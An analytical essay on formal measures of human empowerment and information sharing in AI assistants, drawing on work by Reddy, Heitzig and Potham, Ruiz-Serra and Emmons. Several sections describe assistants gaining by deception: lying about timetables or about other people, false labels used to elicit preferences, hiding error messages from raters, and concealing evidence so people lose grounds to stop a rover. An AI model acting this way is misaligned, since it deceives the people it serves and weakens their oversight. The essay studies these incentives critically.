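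The rule doesn't protect the right not to know, because telling a patient their test result doesn't count as losing a fact. A designer could count lost ignorance as a loss too, but the rule would then penalize volunteering information again. The rule also wouldn't penalize lies or silence as long as the records survived. An assistant could, without penalty, put the notice about the invoices on page 400 of a document that the person is free to read.

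A budget for search time would help with a fact buried on page 400. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines feasible empowerment, which includes only the action sequences within an agent's budget. A designer could similarly count a fact as lost if the person couldn't find it within an hour. The assistant would then have a reason to keep information easy to find, though still none to mention it. Deadlines are harder. A warning about a misdirected payment is of little use after the bank's deadline for recalling it, even if the record remains available. To count that delay as a loss, the designer has to know what the person would have done with the warning.

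## Tying beliefs to truth and to goals

None of the restrictions on belief empowerment both penalizes false answers and rewards volunteering useful ones. To do both, a designer has to compare the person's beliefs with the facts, or with what the person manages to do while holding them.

### Scoring accuracy

Mutual information between the facts and a person's belief doesn't measure whether the belief is true. Suppose the panel's wiring is straight or crossed with equal probability, and an assistant tells a visitor which, and the visitor believes it. If the assistant always tells the truth, the mutual information between wiring and belief is 1 bit. If the assistant always lies, the visitor is always wrong, but the mutual information is still 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the lying could work out the wiring from the visitor's belief. The visitor is like Shannon's receiver at p = 1, who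 doesn't know that the channel flips every digit.

A logarithmic score does separate the two cases. It is the logarithm of the probability that the person gives to the truth:

score = log₂ b(true state).

A visitor who is certain of the truth scores 0, the highest possible score. One who gives each wiring 50% scores −1. One who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and one who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

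Nobody gains on average from being more confident than their evidence allows. If a belief is right with probability p, a person who holds it with confidence b has an average score of

p log₂ b + (1−p) log₂(1−b),

which is highest at b = p. Visitors who are 90% sure and right nine times in ten average −0.47. If they are right only half the time, they average −1.74, which is worse than admitting that they have no idea.

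This removes the assistant's reason to avoid raising doubts. When one honest test lowers a visitor's confidence in the wrong wiring from 99% to 50%, their logarithmic score rises from −6.64 to −1, although their belief-averaged empowerment falls.

The assistant often doesn't know the truth either, so it has to average the score over its own belief. Writing b_A for the assistant's belief and b_P for the person's, the average is

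Σ b_A(s) log₂ b_P(s) = −H(b_A) − D(b_A‖b_P), summing over the states s.

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows when the person gives little probability to states that the assistant considers likely. What the assistant shows the person doesn't affect its own uncertainty H(b_A), so it can raise the expected score only by bringing the person's belief closer to its own.

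### Changing what people see

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes an assistant based on this rule, using a method called assistive state estimation. The method is meant for people whose perception misleads them in systematic ways, such as an operator steering a robot over a delayed video link. At each step, the assistant updates its own belief from the real observation. It then predicts what the person would believe after each observation it could show them, and shows the one that minimizes D(b_A‖b_P).

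The prediction requires a model of how this particular person turns observations into beliefs. Behavior alone can't supply one, because it doesn't separate what a person believes from what they want. Reddy and colleagues get around this by asking people, after each episode, what they were trying to do. The assistant works out a nearly ideal policy π for that task, and then looks for the beliefs that would make the person's actual moves sensible:

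P(action | observations) = Σ π(action|s) × b_θ(s | observations), summing over the states s.

Here θ describes the person's perception, and the assistant chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. The assistant needs to know the task only while learning θ. The method attributes every mistake to perception, so it would treat a player with clumsy fingers as one with bad eyesight.

Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks. The first row of the table compares the assistant with rows of pixels in random order, and the other rows compare it with no assistance.

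| Task | Obstacle | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a handwritten digit | One row of pixels visible at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% |
| Driving a simulated car | The video froze for five steps out of every ten | A prediction of the current view | Better driving (p < 0.001) |
| Finding a place from descriptions of nearby objects | The person's map left out some objects | Only distinctive objects that were on the map | Faster arrival (p < 0.01) |
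| Landing a spacecraft | Players tended to land at an unsafe angle | An exaggerated tilt indicator | Less tilt (p < 0.05) |

In the landing game, the assistant controlled only the tilt indicator. The researchers suspected that players underestimate small tilts, and the assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt by a different amount for each player. The researchers describe the idea as a way to "trick" people into the correct estimate. An accuracy score permits this because it measures the accuracy of the player's belief, not of the indicator. But the trick depends on the player reading the indicator in their usual way. A player who finds out about the exaggeration may correct for it a second time, and a colleague who glances at the same screen gets the wrong angle. Reddy and colleagues assume that people don't change how they interpret what they see once the assistance begins, though they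 report that in practice such changes tended to help.

They also point out that they couldn't measure what the participants believed, so some other feature of the assistance may have improved performance. For direct evidence, they simulated people walking through a model of a house and hearing the name of one nearby object at a time. Without assistance, the object was often a wall or a floor. The assistant instead named landmarks such as showers and gym equipment. The average log probability that the simulated people gave to their true position rose from −1.70 to −0.72, and the share who reached their goal rose from 73% to 100%. The assistant had an exact model of these people's perception, which nobody has for a real person.

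The method brings people's beliefs closer to the assistant's, which may also be wrong. In the driving task, the assistant saw the same delayed video as the driver, and its imperfect predictions still helped. The researchers conclude that an assistant only has to be more accurate than the person. A less accurate assistant following the same rule would pass its mistakes on to the person. In their later work on interfaces (2022), the three researchers used mutual information instead of matching beliefs, and raised the problem of permuted keybindings.

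An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish important facts from trivial ones. An assistant with time for one message earns the same score for telling a visitor which of two factories made the panel as for telling them which of two ways it is wired. In these experiments, the designers had decided which facts mattered by choosing what to include in the state, which in the landing game was only the angle of the craft.

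### Scoring the goals a person would reach

A fact about the panel matters to a visitor if it changes which lamp they manage to light. Heitzig and Potham base their measure on this kind of success in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and again in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). Their measure is close to the one Turner suggested in his comment, which was people's average ability to achieve goals. Their assistant works through a long list of things the person might want and uses a model of how the person would behave if they wanted each one. It doesn't guess which of these the person actually wants.

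A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the left lamp is on. Goal-attainment capability is 1 if the current state s is in g, and 0 if everything has ended without reaching g. Otherwise it is

C(s,g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′,g) at the next state s′,

where γ, just below 1, discounts for delay. The expectation assumes that the person pursues g in the way they really would, mistakes included, while the assistant follows its actual policy. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

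individual power = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, summing over the possible goals g.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from requirements on the score. If every capability shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of two situations should stay the same, so each capability must be raised to a power. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should raise the score, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. A person's power in two unrelated games should add up, which requires the logarithm. They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and one who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever they do scores −log₂ k.

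The next table shows the formula's results for the panel, calculated by hand with straight wiring, ζ = 2, no discount, and the two lamps as the possible goals. State empowerment is 1 bit in every row.

| The visitor | Capability: left lamp | Capability: right lamp | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the wiring | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Hasn't noticed button B | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Doesn't know the wiring, so guesses | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
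| Learns the wiring after pressing | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
| Is certain of the wrong wiring | 0 | 0 | Minus infinity |

The score ranks a false belief below ignorance and gives no credit for information that arrives too late. The other measures failed to produce this ranking. Effective empowerment also falls when the visitor always wants the left lamp, but this score doesn't, because it covers goals they might have rather than the one they have today.

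The two kinds of score are more closely related than they look. Suppose a visitor is unsure of the wiring and chooses each button with a probability equal to their belief that it will work. If b is their confidence in the true wiring, each capability is b, and their individual power is

log₂(2b²) = 1 + 2 log₂ b,

or one bit plus twice their logarithmic score. For a visitor who always picks the likelier button, the connection breaks. They score 1 bit if they are 51% sure of the truth and minus infinity if they are 51% sure of the opposite, so an assistant has nothing to gain from making a correct belief more certain.

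Heitzig and Potham combine several people's scores with a formula that gives extra weight to whoever has the least power, so one person at minus infinity would bring the total to minus infinity, whatever the assistant did for everybody else. They avoid this by requiring every state to belong to some goal, so that one goal is always already attained. On the panel, that means adding the goal "both lamps off". The informed visitor then scores 1.58 bits, the guessing one 0.58 and the misinformed one 0, so their ranking is the same and every score is finite.

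In 2025, Heitzig and Potham relied on a weaker condition, that every possible course of events fulfills at least one goal. The panel meets this condition, since one lamp always comes on. The misinformed visitor still scores minus infinity, because each lamp comes on only when they want the other. Random errors would also keep the score finite. For example, a visitor who presses the unintended button one time in a hundred scores −12.3 bits.

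A designer also has to decide whose probabilities to use. The table uses the true wiring. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham present, as one of several possibilities, a version of the measure for partially observed worlds that averages each capability over the person's own belief about the hidden state. A visitor who is certain of the wrong wiring expects to light whichever lamp they want, so this version gives them 1 bit, and the problem of false confidence returns. The designer can avoid this by averaging over the assistant's belief instead and using the person's belief only to predict what they will do.

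### Menus, confirmation and labels

An assistant that maximizes capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. They model a person who picks the option they want, out of k, with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Individual power is then highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

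With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options. By the same formula, the person gets the option they want only 53% of the time. A menu of five would raise that to 83% but lower their individual power from 2.40 bits to 1.80. Most people would call a menu overwhelming if they failed to get what they wanted almost half the time. A designer who agrees has to raise ζ, and at ζ = 5 the best menu has about five options.

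The assistant also sometimes asks for confirmation. Suppose a person can order one of two things, says the wrong one 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the capability for each goal is 0.891. If it asks back once and starts again whenever the answers differ, the capability is 0.964. Asking back twice gives 0.958, because the extra delay lowers capability more than the extra safety raises it. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated that the assistant would ask twice, but their formula left out the delay in the first round.

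Confirmation works in this model because each slip is independent of the last. It helps much less with errors caused by a false belief. A visitor who is wrongly certain that the wiring is crossed will press the wrong button and then confirm that they meant to press it.

Labels address this kind of error. In an example from the 2025 supplement, an assistant can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. The assistant can label two buttons and commit to following the labels, offer two unlabeled buttons, or do A without asking. With unlabeled buttons, the person has to guess, so at ζ = 2 their individual power is −1 bit, the same as for the visitor who guesses. With labels, their power rises toward 1 bit as they make fewer mistakes. If the assistant does A without asking, their power is 0 bits.

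The assistant would therefore choose to label the buttons, but if it couldn't, it would do A and leave the person no choice. Likewise, on the panel, an assistant that couldn't explain the wiring could raise a guessing visitor from −1 bit to 0 by connecting both buttons to the left lamp. This happens because an exponent above 1 rewards reliability, and taking away a person's options can make their results more reliable.

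Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result about commitments. If the person reasons perfectly and the assistant always takes the best action, the assistant never loses by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. It usually gains, because the person can plan better when they know how the assistant will react. Heitzig and Potham note that nobody can communicate a complicated policy in full, so a real assistant would have to choose which parts to announce.

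A commitment informs people about the assistant, but it is a conjecture that the assistant would also inform them about the rest of the world. Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that it would try to improve people's decisions by "providing useful information", reducing uncertainty and teaching skills. The lamp calculation supports this for facts that affect the listed goals. The one experiment in the 2025 paper doesn't test it, because the assistant had nothing to tell the simulated person. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the person's way on a small grid.

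### Useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another. It would have a reason to do so whenever accurate expectations lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two people fish the same lake, and each will take all they can unless they expect the other to retaliate. Neither would actually retaliate, and if both know this, they will empty the lake and have nothing to catch the next year. An assistant that tells each of them that the other is vengeful preserves the fish and much of both people's individual power.

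To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting from the assistant's reward a penalty for any divergence between what people expect of one another and the assistant's own model of how people behave. In effect, the penalty scores the accuracy of people's beliefs, but only their beliefs about other people. It would also give the assistant a reason to share its model. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the proposal, and its success would depend on how heavily the designer weighted the penalty, since a large enough gain in power could still outweigh the penalty for lying.

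The proposed penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behavior, which leaves a gap. Suppose a commuter always arrives ten minutes later than they planned. An assistant that maximizes their individual power could tell them that the nine o'clock train leaves at ten to nine. They catch the train and go on believing the wrong timetable. The lie makes them more likely to reach their goals, and the penalty doesn't apply to it. Unlike the exaggerated tilt indicator, a false signal meant to produce a true belief, this lie leads to the right action by producing a false belief. To count against it, an accuracy score would have to cover timetables as well as people.

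### From attainment to capacity

Individual power and empowerment both come out in bits, and a designer might hope that raising one raises the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place them in a single chain of inequalities. Between the two they put goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the course of events that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted. The chain is

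floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment.

The floor follows from Fano's inequality, which links the error rate of guesses to the information behind them. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with is right at least as often as the person succeeds. For that to be possible, the outcome must carry a minimum amount of information about the goal. This minimum is the floor, and it rises with individual power. For two equally likely goals that the person reaches with probability c, where c is at least ½, it is 1 − H₂(c), or 0.531 bits at c = 0.9.

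On the panel, the chain shows where knowledge enters. These values are hand calculations for a visitor who is equally likely to want either lamp.

| The visitor | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the wiring | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Guesses | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is certain of the wrong wiring | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

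A guessing visitor controls the lamp, but their choices are unrelated to what they want, so revelation falls to 0. Revelation returns to its full value when the visitor is certain of the wrong wiring, because the lamp then always shows which one they didn't want. Of the four columns, only the floor differs between this visitor and one who knows the wiring.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that each quantity in the chain can be large while the one before it is zero. To separate capacity from the other quantities, they describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can give the person a board of seven switches that serve none of these goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight choices per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Alternatively, the assistant can freeze the board and make the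 goals reachable. The person can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible courses of events and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore provides the switches, and the person can reach none of their goals, although the other policy would have let them reach whichever they wanted. Adding switches or steps widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

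They separate revelation from attainment by relabeling the outcomes. An interface delivers what the person wants with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. With two equally likely goals, revelation is 0.9 bits, since nine outcomes in ten identify the goal completely and the tenth reveals nothing. Swapping the outcomes for the two goals leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, but the person now never gets what they want. This resembles the earlier example of the believed liar, except that the fault is in the interface rather than in the visitor's beliefs.

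These two cases are designed to make the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person could choose among eight actions and wanted one of five outcomes. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Capacity and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8%. They compare this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated scores would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time. They acknowledge that the setup favored agreement, because every outcome was something the person might want and the person always knew which action was most likely to bring it about. The simulations therefore don't show how the three scores compare when people are ignorant or have false beliefs.

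For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second floor, which a company could estimate from its logs. It requires the share P of sessions in which people got what they were after, and the average number K of the N possible goals that a session fulfills, intended or not. K/N is then the success rate that chance alone would produce, and revelation is at least

P log₂[P/(K/N)] + (1−P) log₂[(1−P)/(1−K/N)].

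With four possible goals (N), one fulfilled per session (K) and a success rate (P) of 90%, the floor is 1.37 bits. With a success rate of zero it is still 0.42 bits, because the outcomes of a system that never gives people what they want still carry information about what they wanted. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore check that P is above K/N. They also have to ask people what they wanted, as Reddy's team did. Ruiz-Serra's team recommends the formula for monitoring but warns against training on it, since rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable.

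### Knowledge as a goal

So far the goals have been about lamps, fish and trains, and knowledge has only been a means to them. People also want to know things for their own sake, such as who their grandparents were. None of these papers treats knowing something as a goal. The rest of this argument is an inference from the papers' definitions, and its figures are hand calculations.

If the state includes the person's beliefs, knowing a fact can be defined as a set of states, like any other goal. Knowing the panel's wiring, for example, is the set of all states in which the person gives at least 99% probability to the panel's actual wiring. The definition has to mention both the belief and the fact. If the goal were only to believe that the heating is on high, a dummy thermostat would achieve it even if the heating were off.

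The next table applies individual power to one yes-or-no fact, using the same kinds of assistant as the four-facts example. It assumes the person believes whatever they hear, and again uses ζ = 2 and no discount.

| What the assistant does | Capability: know the fact | Capability: stay undecided | Power if only knowing is a goal | Power if both are goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully on request | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
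| Tells everything | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Answers by coin toss | ½ | 1 | −2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Lies on request | 0 | 1 | Minus infinity | 0 bits |
| Refuses to answer and shreds the records | 0 | 1 | Minus infinity | 0 bits |

If knowing is the only goal, volunteering a fact carries no penalty and lying carries a severe one. The versions of belief empowerment couldn't produce both results together. Adding the goal of staying undecided protects the right not to know, but it also makes telling the person everything score as low as lying and shredding again. A designer could include the second goal for genetic tests and leave it out for invoices, but the formula doesn't determine which facts belong in which group.

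Choosing goals by a general rule would be worse. Heitzig and Potham discuss making every possible state a goal, so that nobody can tamper with the list. Once beliefs are part of the state, the list includes states in which the person is wrong, such as "the wiring is straight and I believe it is crossed", and an assistant would get credit for making such a state easy to achieve.

Deadlines are easier to include. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals about a sequence of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Learning about the misdirected payment before the bank's deadline for recalling it is a goal of the same type. If an assistant sends its report a day late, the person has no capability for that goal.

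Making knowledge a goal still doesn't give the assistant a reason to speak first. Capability measures what would happen if the person pursued the goal. Someone who set out to learn whether their invoices were reaching the right address would ask and get an honest answer, so their capability is already 1 before the assistant says anything. An ordinary goal, such as customers receiving their invoices, can give the assistant a reason. A person who wants this and believes it is already happening does nothing, so the invoices keep going to the wrong address. Their capability for this goal is 0 until the assistant tells them. The incentive therefore depends on the assistant's model of how the person behaves. If the assistant assumes that anyone who cares about their invoices checks the address every week, the calculated capability is close to 1 whether or not it mentions the error, so it gains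 almost nothing by doing so.

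## When an assistant gains by limiting what people see

Several of the measures discussed so far give an assistant a reason to withhold information, sometimes about its own mistakes. Emmons and colleagues found that even an assistant that pursued exactly what the person wants would sometimes have to hide things from them, so the measures are not the only possible cause.

The earlier definitions are based on the partially observable assistance game. In this game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. A pair of policies, one for each, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

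An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the person more information. One signal gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the reverse. For example, a temperature reading of 36.8 degrees gives more information than one rounded to 37, because the exact reading can't be recovered from the rounded one. An assistant that skips a report because it is busy putting out a fire is not interfering, because reporting instead would have a different effect on the state.

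In some games, sharing the person's reward is enough to make the assistant reveal information. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and earns 0. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation and earn 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will record its failures.

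In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a different objective, in which people rate an AI system's behavior and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. If the raters see only part of what happened, the system can get higher ratings by hiding error messages. Lang's team proves that, under certain conditions, such training is guaranteed to produce systems that make their performance look better than it is.

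### A list with versions missing

The assistant in the logging example knows nothing that the person couldn't also know. Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant never needs to interfere when both play optimally. But an assistant might know something that it has no way to tell the person.

In their example, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are unavailable, and some of the available ones won't work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list. This gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and every one except leaving the list alone counts as interference. The person then picks a version from the list and gets a reward of 1 if it works.

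In the formal version of the example, all combinations of available and compatible versions are equally likely, provided that at least one version is both. A person who sees the full list has no better strategy than picking at random, which works 53% of the time by hand calculation. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, any pick works. The assistant interferes in every optimal pair of policies, even though leaving the list alone carries no penalty and the person also plays optimally.

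This seems to contradict a classic theorem that free information never makes a single decision maker worse off, since they can always ignore it. A person with the full list can ignore part of it, but they don't know which part to ignore. When the assistant deletes version 7, the person doesn't learn that version 7 is available. But because the assistant chose to delete version 7 and not version 6, the shorter list reflects what the assistant knows about compatibility.

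Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by judging the assistant's whole policy. A policy interferes if some other policy with the same effects would give more information to a person who knows which policy the assistant follows. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions work. So the policy doesn't interfere, even though most of the actions it leads to are interference.

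By this standard, every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. If an optimal assistant withheld information, it could switch to the more informative policy, and the person could ignore the extra information and act as before. This extends the old argument about ignoring information from one decision-maker to two who share a goal.

The definition also covers omissions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and could reveal this by visibly trying the handle, without changing anything else, then not trying the handle counts as interference.

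The reconciliation relies on the person knowing the policy. Suppose a colleague has recommended version 7, and the person doesn't know about the filter. They can still install a version that works, but they will believe that version 7 isn't available.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person everything it observes, the two have an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what the person sees. They still expect interference to matter for assistants that can write, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

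### A false label that works as a question

The assistant's second reason to interfere is that it needs to learn something from the person. In another of Emmons's examples, a person picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later pick one for them. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is optimized for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. The assistant knows neither preference.

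Suppose the two options for each preference are equally likely, and today both computers are CPU machines from different makers. Getting the preferred maker today is worth 1, and getting the preferred type of machine later is worth 10.

| What the assistant shows today | Today's reward | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both machines as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One machine falsely labeled as GPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

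With honest labels, the person picks their favorite maker, which reveals nothing about GPUs, and the assistant has to guess later. With the false label, their choice shows which type they prefer. They end up with their favorite maker only half the time, but the assistant then gets the more valuable choice right. (The totals are hand calculations from the example's rewards.)

This also counts as interference by the policy standard. It can happen even when the assistant has no private information, and letting the assistant talk doesn't remove it. In principle, the person could signal their preference by picking the left computer to mean "GPU" and the right one to mean "CPU", whatever they thought of the two machines. Nobody would do this without agreeing on it first, so Emmons and colleagues treat it as implausible. They prove that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if it and the person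 can message each other, since the person can then state their preference.

Emmons and colleagues reply that asking about every decision would be tedious when an assistant makes many of them. That is true but a poor defence of this lie, because one question about GPUs would have been enough.

### People who choose noisily

The third reason needs no private information on either side, only a person who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to

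exp(β × the option's expected value).

As with Heitzig and Potham's menus, a larger β means fewer mistakes. Mistakes are also rarer when more is at stake, because the expected values are then further apart.

A person has to run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a long manual page with the exact values or a short summary with only the name of the right setting. A person who reads the summary expects the right setting to be worth 4. The results at β = 1 are as follows.

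| Page | Value of the right setting, as the person sees it | They choose it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Long | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Long, both cases together | | 86.5% | 3.862 |
| Short | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The short page scores 0.066 higher than the long one, so the optimal assistant withholds the long one. The long page does worse because people who learn that a choice hardly matters make it carelessly, while those who expect 4 are careful every time. It is debatable whether this carelessness is a mistake. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the long page being more complicated and therefore easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length.

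By the same formula, the short page is better only when β is above about 0.77, and its advantage shrinks toward zero as β grows further. Emmons and colleagues prove that someone who chooses almost at random never loses by getting more information. For people who rarely make mistakes, hiding information helps only if it concerns how much better the best option is, not which option is best. Talking doesn't remove this reason for hiding information, because the extra information itself leads to the mistakes.

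*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also gives an example in which a noisy chooser does better with less information, but it is mainly about a platform that only wants people to buy. If buyers never make mistakes, the platform does best by putting the same quality badge on every product above some cutoff, set so low that a buyer who sees the badge is only just willing to buy. Noisy buyers who are only just willing will buy half the time, so the platform should give the badge to fewer products and be open about the rest.

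So how much a system hides is a poor guide to whose interests it serves. A platform that exploits its customers should tell the noisy ones at least as much as the rational ones, while an assistant that shares a noisy person's goals may have reason to tell that person less than it would tell a rational one.

### Five products

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and hides the products that look worst to it. The person then chooses noisily among the rest, based on the first quality.

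The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The next table gives hand-calculated averages for the two extremes, a person who always picks the best product they can see and one who picks at random.

| The person picks | Products the assistant knows about | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best they see | 0 | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
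| The best they see | 2 | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| The best they see | 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 |
| At random | 2 | 1.000 | 1.052 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.208 |

The simulations show the same pattern. An assistant that knows nothing beyond what the person knows should hide nothing. The more it knows, the more it should hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also takes away something the person knew. If the person chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products out of five, which amounts to choosing for them.

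In the game, the assistant has no gentler option, such as recommending a product, and the person learns nothing from a product's absence. The game shows how the incentive changes with knowledge and noise, but not how often a real assistant would face it.

There is some evidence from real people that more information isn't always better. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a system to decide when to show people extra information, such as another program's prediction. For each kind of case, it estimates

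value of information = people's error rate without the information − their error rate with it.

If the system can show the information only so often, it does best by showing it in the cases where its value is highest, and never where its value is negative. On benchmark data, this rule led to better decisions than always or never showing the information. In two user studies, it did at least as well as letting participants request the information, though the advantage varied between tasks. Another comparison suggests that people may follow advice less when they haven't asked for it.

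### Beliefs that are too expensive to align

An assistant can also share everything it observes and still fail to convince the person. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study teams in which an AI system proposes each action and a person either allows it or overrides it. Overriding costs the person some effort c. They override when

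(value of the best action, as they see it) − (value of the proposed action, as they see it) > c.

Both values depend on what the person believes about the hidden state. If their belief differs from the assistant's, they may block an action they would welcome if they knew what the assistant knows. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem.

In their example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. It can measure a rock from a distance, and its sensor is much better than the person thinks. The assistant would measure all the rocks from the starting corner and fetch the good ones. But the person considers those readings nearly worthless and insists on driving to each rock first.

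Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distant reading is right 95% of the time, but the person believes it is right only 55% of the time. The person allows a pickup once they are 90% sure that a rock is good. One good reading raises the assistant's confidence that the rock is good from 50% to 95%, but raises the person's only to 55%, so the person needs 11 good readings in a row. If each reading takes one step and the rock is six steps away, driving there is quicker.

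The paper's theorem bounds how far apart the two beliefs can be after the next step, using the same divergence D as Reddy's accuracy score. If the world changes at random, old disagreements fade because old beliefs go out of date. Rocks don't change, so in the rover's world only more measurements can bring the beliefs together, and measurements take time. Aligning the person's beliefs can therefore be necessary for helping them but too slow to be worth it. This part of the paper is theoretical. In the paper's simulations, the assistant learned to predict overrides and propose actions that the person would accept, but in worlds that both parties could see completely.

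The trade-off suggests another reason for an assistant to interfere with what people see, though Çelikok and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. If the assistant could report "good rock" without mentioning where it took the reading, the person would stop objecting after one report. The rover would collect the same rocks sooner, but the person would lose their only grounds for stopping it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, covers the related problem of shutdown when people have limited information.

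### Judging a case of interference

Withholding information doesn't by itself show that an assistant's objective is bad. A reviewer first needs to establish what the withholding achieves for the person. They can run the assistant with and without it and compare the results that the person cares about, much as Giacchetta and colleagues compare error rates. The assistant's own score is unsuitable for this comparison because an assistant that maximizes belief-averaged empowerment can raise its score by withholding a doubt about the wiring, without helping the visitor.

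It also matters whether the person would accept the arrangement if they knew about it. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants to disclose when they interfere and to let people override it. Disclosure is also a useful test, because only some kinds of interference still work after it. The shortened CUDA list works at least as well once the person knows about the filter. So does the short manual page, which most people would be glad to get with a link to the long one. The false GPU label stops working, because a person who knows the labels may be false has no reason to choose by them. Hiding error messages from raters also stops working.

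Failing this experiment is a reason to ask the people concerned before going further, but it doesn't prove bad intent. The exaggerated tilt indicator in Reddy's landing game helped players, and might have stopped helping if they had known it was exaggerated.

People also can't override an action they don't know about, such as a deletion they never hear about. This problem doesn't arise in Çelikok's model, because the person always sees the proposed action before it happens. But people already face it when assistants search the web and return only a summary, and Emmons and colleagues expect people to see a shrinking share of what their assistants do.

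### Which reasons apply to capacity

An assistant that maximizes a capacity has only some of these reasons to interfere. The CUDA list shows which measures preserve the first reason. Suppose all ten versions are available and five of them work. The output is the version that ends up running, and all failures count as one outcome. The person thinks any version has an even chance of working unless they know better. The figures are again hand calculations.

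| What the person sees | State empowerment | Belief-averaged empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All ten versions | 2.58 bits | 1.66 bits |
| The five that work, without knowing about the filter | 2.32 bits | 1.16 bits |
| The five that work, knowing about the filter | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| All ten, with the five that work marked | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

Under state empowerment, the assistant has no reason to shorten the list, because the full list allows one more outcome, failure. Under belief-averaged empowerment, it has a reason only if the person knows about the filter, so it would also gain by disclosing the filter. Marking the versions scores highest, which is consistent with the theorem that an assistant that can talk doesn't need to delete anything.

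The false GPU label example depends on the assistant and the person sharing a reward. Capacity doesn't depend on what the person wants, so an assistant that maximizes it gains nothing by finding out what they want, whether by tricking them or by asking.

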